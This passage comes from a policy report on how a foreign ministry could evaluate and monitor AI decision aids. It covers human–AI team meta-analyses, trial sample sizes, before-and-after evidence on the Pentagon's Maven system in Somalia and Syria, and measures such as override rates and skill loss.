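Only 34 comparisons involved creation tasks, and the gain on them could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. For a ministry, this is mildly encouraging about using AI to help draft options but discouraging about using it to help choose between them. A possible explanation for the last two rows, suggested by Vaccaro and colleagues, is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it cannot.

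The comparison is slightly biased against the combination. If people and AI are equally good, luck will still put one of them ahead in any small experiment, and the combination is then compared with the score that luck raised. This may explain part of the loss, but probably not a result as large as −0.54.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, but newer evidence on generative AI also shows a loss. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 comparisons had the "AI alone" group needed for the second figure. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. There had been some reason to think the loss was fading, because according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Vaccaro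 and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in studies from 2022 and 2023.

This does not mean people are getting worse at using AI, because as models improve, AI alone outperforms people alone at more tasks, and in the older data those were the tasks where people working with AI did worse than AI alone.

The 2026 figures also have weaknesses. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Small experiments reported larger gains over people working without AI than big ones did, which can happen when small studies that find little benefit go unpublished. The analysis also required peer review, so it lags behind the newest models.

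Two ways of improving the combination look promising. One is to have people and AI do different parts of a task, which was associated with better results in the 2026 analysis. The other is to tell people how each case turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the first analysis. The typical study had a single session with about 30 tasks and no practice, and participants never learned the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions with this feedback. Among studies in which the AI explained its advice, the combination with feedback scored 0.30 above the better of people alone or AI alone, compared with 0.31 below without feedback.

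None of the studies varied the feedback itself, so other differences between them could explain the gap. The idea is still plausible, because people who never find out when the advice was wrong have little chance to learn when to reject it. Diplomats usually wait months to find out, if they ever do, but they could practise on past cases.

A ministry should also measure errors separately from general quality. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed ten studies of health workers using language models. The quality of documentation improved, but factual error rates were still about 26% to 36%. The three studies that measured time found no overall saving. Ten studies are too few for firm conclusions, and medicine differs from diplomacy, but a minister's brief could easily improve in general quality and still contain many factual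 errors.

### Why foreign policy is hard to score

A foreign ministry's tasks, unlike identifying a bird, rarely have a known correct answer. Intentions are hidden and facts are disputed, as described earlier, and Pozniak and Sania point out that the range of possible moves is also unlimited. A negotiator can bring in another state, link two disputes, or even bargain away the institution that enforces the rules.

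Governments also pursue several aims at once, such as security, legitimacy, economic advantage and their own survival in office. Suppose one response to the build-up keeps the peace but loses the country a gas contract, while another protects the contract but upsets an ally. Someone has to decide how much each aim counts before the two responses can be scored. That is a political decision, and a company testing its own product should not make it.

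Pozniak and Sania also looked for research that evaluates AI in this field. They searched 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026 for relevant terms, had GPT-5.5 classify 1,370 of them, and checked the closest matches by hand, which left 12 papers. Five directly concern real-world foreign policy or military decisions, including Rivera and colleagues' escalation games and Lamparth and colleagues' wargame, but none of these five compares officials who have an aid with officials who do not. The other seven use strategy games such as Diplomacy and Civilization as a proxy.

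Evaluations are scarce, but there are more than the 12 that the search found. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and governments may have classified tests. The 12 also exclude the CSIS benchmark, although Pozniak and Sania cite it. They checked a sample of 500 records that the search had rejected and found no direct or proxy evaluations. But with a sample of that size, up to about 0.6% of the rejected records, or more than 400 papers, could still have been wrongly rejected.

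Their proposal is to stop asking whether a model is good at foreign policy and to test it on limited tasks taken from officials' actual work:

| Task | What a test can score |
|---|---|
| Map what each side wants and what limits it | Omissions, sources, marking of uncertainty |
| Detect signs of escalation | Calibration, false alarms, resistance to deception |
| Draft options | Trade-offs covered, legality, presence of non-escalatory options |
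| Review the wording of a text | Accurate citations, ambiguities and obligations found |
| Track whether a state is keeping an agreement | Sources, consistency over time, handling of conflicting reports |

For each task, the designers write a card that sets out the situation, the signals available, how those signals may mislead, and what a person must decide. They also say which parts of the answer they can score directly, which need expert judgement, and which nobody can settle. Pozniak and Sania want the same three-way comparison where possible, and a comparison with how the office works now.

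This is the most workable approach, but good results on every task do not guarantee good decisions. For example, the delay in passing on the embassy's answer about the reservists happened between tasks, so testing each task separately would have missed it. The ministry also needs to run whole exercises from time to time, even though it can run far fewer of them than single-task tests.

### How many cases a trial needs

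Suppose that the ministry tests one task: reading a file on a past crisis and recommending a response. Graders who do not know whether the analyst had the aid mark each recommendation as sound or unsound. Without the aid, 60% are sound, and the ministry hopes for 70% with it. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are these two rates and *p̄* is their average, each group needs

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

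The 1.96 limits to 5% the chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, when none exists. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 60% to 70%. The result is 3.56 / 0.01, or about 356 cases in each group and 712 in all.

Detecting a smaller improvement, such as a rise from 60% to 65%, would take far more cases, about 1,470 in each group. Grading errors also increase the number needed. If graders wrongly mark 10% of sound recommendations as unsound and 10% of unsound ones as sound, they will record true rates of 60% and 70% as 58% and 66%. The ministry would then need about 577 cases in each group.

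Suppose the ministry has 40 analysts. If 20 of them judge one case each with the aid and the other 20 judge one each without it, the trial has only about a 10% chance of detecting the improvement. For the trial to have an 80% chance, the aid would have to raise the share of sound recommendations from 60% to about 96%. A trial this small would probably find "no significant difference" whether or not the aid worked.

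A better plan is for every analyst to judge many cases, half with the aid and half without. With 18 cases each, the ministry gets 360 judgements of each kind. It can also compare each analyst's judgements with and without the aid, so differences in skill between analysts no longer matter much.

But 360 judgements from 40 people are not worth as much as 360 from different people, because the aid may help some analysts more than others. It may also help a lot with one case and do harm in the next. Suppose that the benefit averages 10 points, with a standard deviation of 10 points between analysts and 20 between cases. The approximate chances of detecting it are:

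| Design | Chance of detecting the improvement |
|---|---|
| 40 analysts, one case each | 10% |
| 18 cases each, the same 18 for everyone | 35% |
| 18 cases each, from a pool of 180 | 65% |
| 30 cases each, from a pool of 300 | 85% |

The second and third designs require the same amount of work from the analysts. The third is much better because a result from 18 cases may depend on a few in which the aid was unusually good or bad. At 20 minutes a case, the last design takes each analyst 10 hours, which the ministry could spread over two months.

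The ministry may find it harder to collect 300 suitable files than to find the hours. Forecasting questions are easier to collect, and a Brier score carries more information than a mark of "sound" or "unsound". If the ministry can manage only the third design, it should publish the uncertainty with the result. If the measured gain were 10 points, the true average gain would probably be between 2 and 18.

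A few details can spoil even a large trial:

- Chance should decide which cases an analyst judges with the aid, and no analyst should see the same case twice.
- Analysts should have the same total time with and without the aid, including the time they spend checking its output.
- The aid should be wrong about as often as it is in real use. Random errors, as in the West Point experiment, test whether people can spot bad advice but not whether the aid improves their work.
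- The model must not know how the cases ended.

Staff should also run the system alone on every case. This takes little effort, and it lets the ministry see whether its analysts are improving on the system's advice or making it worse.

### Field figures on Maven

Governments seldom run such trials before they adopt a system. By April 2026 the Pentagon was already turning Maven into a formal programme of record, according to CSET's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The public evidence on Maven's effects is mainly before-and-after comparisons.

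The most impressive reported result concerns the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Kahn and colleagues, citing Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), report that the corps, with 20 people using Maven, performed about as well as the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which needed more than 2,000 support staff. They also write that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. This may be the staffing figure in another form, since 2,000 divided by 20 is also 100.

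A gap that large is unlikely to be an accident, so it is good evidence that Maven saves labour, though it is less clear how much of the saving is due to Maven. Computers, sensors and communications all improved after 2003, and the two headcounts may not cover the same jobs. The comparison also does not show whether the 20 people chose better targets. Working faster does not improve a cell's decisions if it picks the wrong building, as with the school at Minab.

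The figures from Somalia concern harm instead of speed. Maven arrived at an airbase there in December 2017, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, cites. Airwars counted alleged US strikes and civilian deaths in the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the totals, to which the last row adds a simple division:

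| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths came from the rise in deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven to one in five, but the first period had so few strikes that this could easily be due to chance.

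Maven may have raised the number of strikes, since one of its purposes is to find more targets faster. But US policy changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules that had required commanders to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and made more use of contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more deaths without any AI.

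Shabibi writes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. This is a fair reply to people who say it did, but it is not evidence that Maven increased harm. Without Maven, more or fewer people might have been killed under the looser rules. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the published reply includes no supporting figures.

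The death counts are also uncertain. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (February 2020) gave Airwars' range for all US actions in Somalia since 2007 as 71 to 139 deaths, while the US military acknowledged two. The minimum for just the four years in the table is now 104, so Airwars must have raised its estimates since then. Common Dreams reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing information about civilian harm in 2025, which will make later periods harder to check.

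A system's own success rate can mislead, as a 2019 raid in Syria shows. Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat later told the US broadcaster NPR that he had been going home with two friends. The friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review. The vehicle would count as a success for Maven in a table of detections, whichever account is true.

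Researchers could settle much of this question if the Pentagon published which strikes used Maven. They could then compare strikes with and without it in the same months and under the same rules, though they would still have to allow for the possibility that commanders used Maven for the harder cases.

The border ministry could plan a better comparison from the start by drawing lots to give half its country desks the aid in January and the rest in July. A policy change in March would affect both halves, so a difference between them would be more likely to come from the aid. With only a dozen or so desks, the comparison would detect only large effects on speed or errors.

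### What to watch after adoption

A trial tests one version of a system with one group of people, and both will change. The ministry therefore has to keep measuring whether the aid improves decisions after it is adopted.

Staff should keep a set of test cases and rerun them whenever the supplier changes the model. They should check each task separately, because a new version can be better on average but worse at one task, such as reading treaty texts. If the new version makes different mistakes, officers who have learned where the old one fails will look for errors in the wrong places, so the ministry should also repeat part of the trial with people. The test cases must stay private, because Pozniak and Sania warn that test questions can leak into training data. They also warn that one bad update could mislead several ministries and allies at once if they depend on the same supplier.

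The **override rate**, the share of recommendations that officials reject, means little by itself. Suppose a system makes 200 recommendations a quarter, of which 20 are wrong. In the first quarter, officials reject 40, including 16 of the wrong ones. A year later they reject 10, including four of the wrong ones. The number of wrong recommendations they accept has risen from four to 16, even though the fall in the override rate from 20% to 5% could be read as growing confidence in a good system. If all 10 rejected recommendations had been wrong, the override rate would still be 5%, but officials would have accepted 10 wrong ones instead of 16 and rejected no right ones. To tell these situations apart, staff have to check a random sample of the recommendations that officials accepted.

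**Errors found later.** A fall in reported errors may only mean that people have stopped looking. To estimate how many remain, two reviewers can check the same briefs separately. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the two reviewers found 16 errors, so about four are still undiscovered. The real number will be higher if some errors are hard for anyone to spot, because both reviewers will tend to miss the same ones.

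**Lost skills.** The experiments in the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues measured performance on particular tasks, so they do not establish what happens to people's skills over the long term. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists the erosion of human judgement among the risks of current systems, along with blurred responsibility and decisions that are faster but harder to justify. A ministry can test for all three. Twice a year, analysts could work through a few new cases without the aid, and graders could compare their scores with those from the original trial. Each analyst could then explain a recent real decision without opening the system, and name the person responsible for it. New recruits need separate attention because they may never have learned to do the work unaided, and so have no earlier score for comparison. The ministry could have them write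 their first 20 briefs without the aid.
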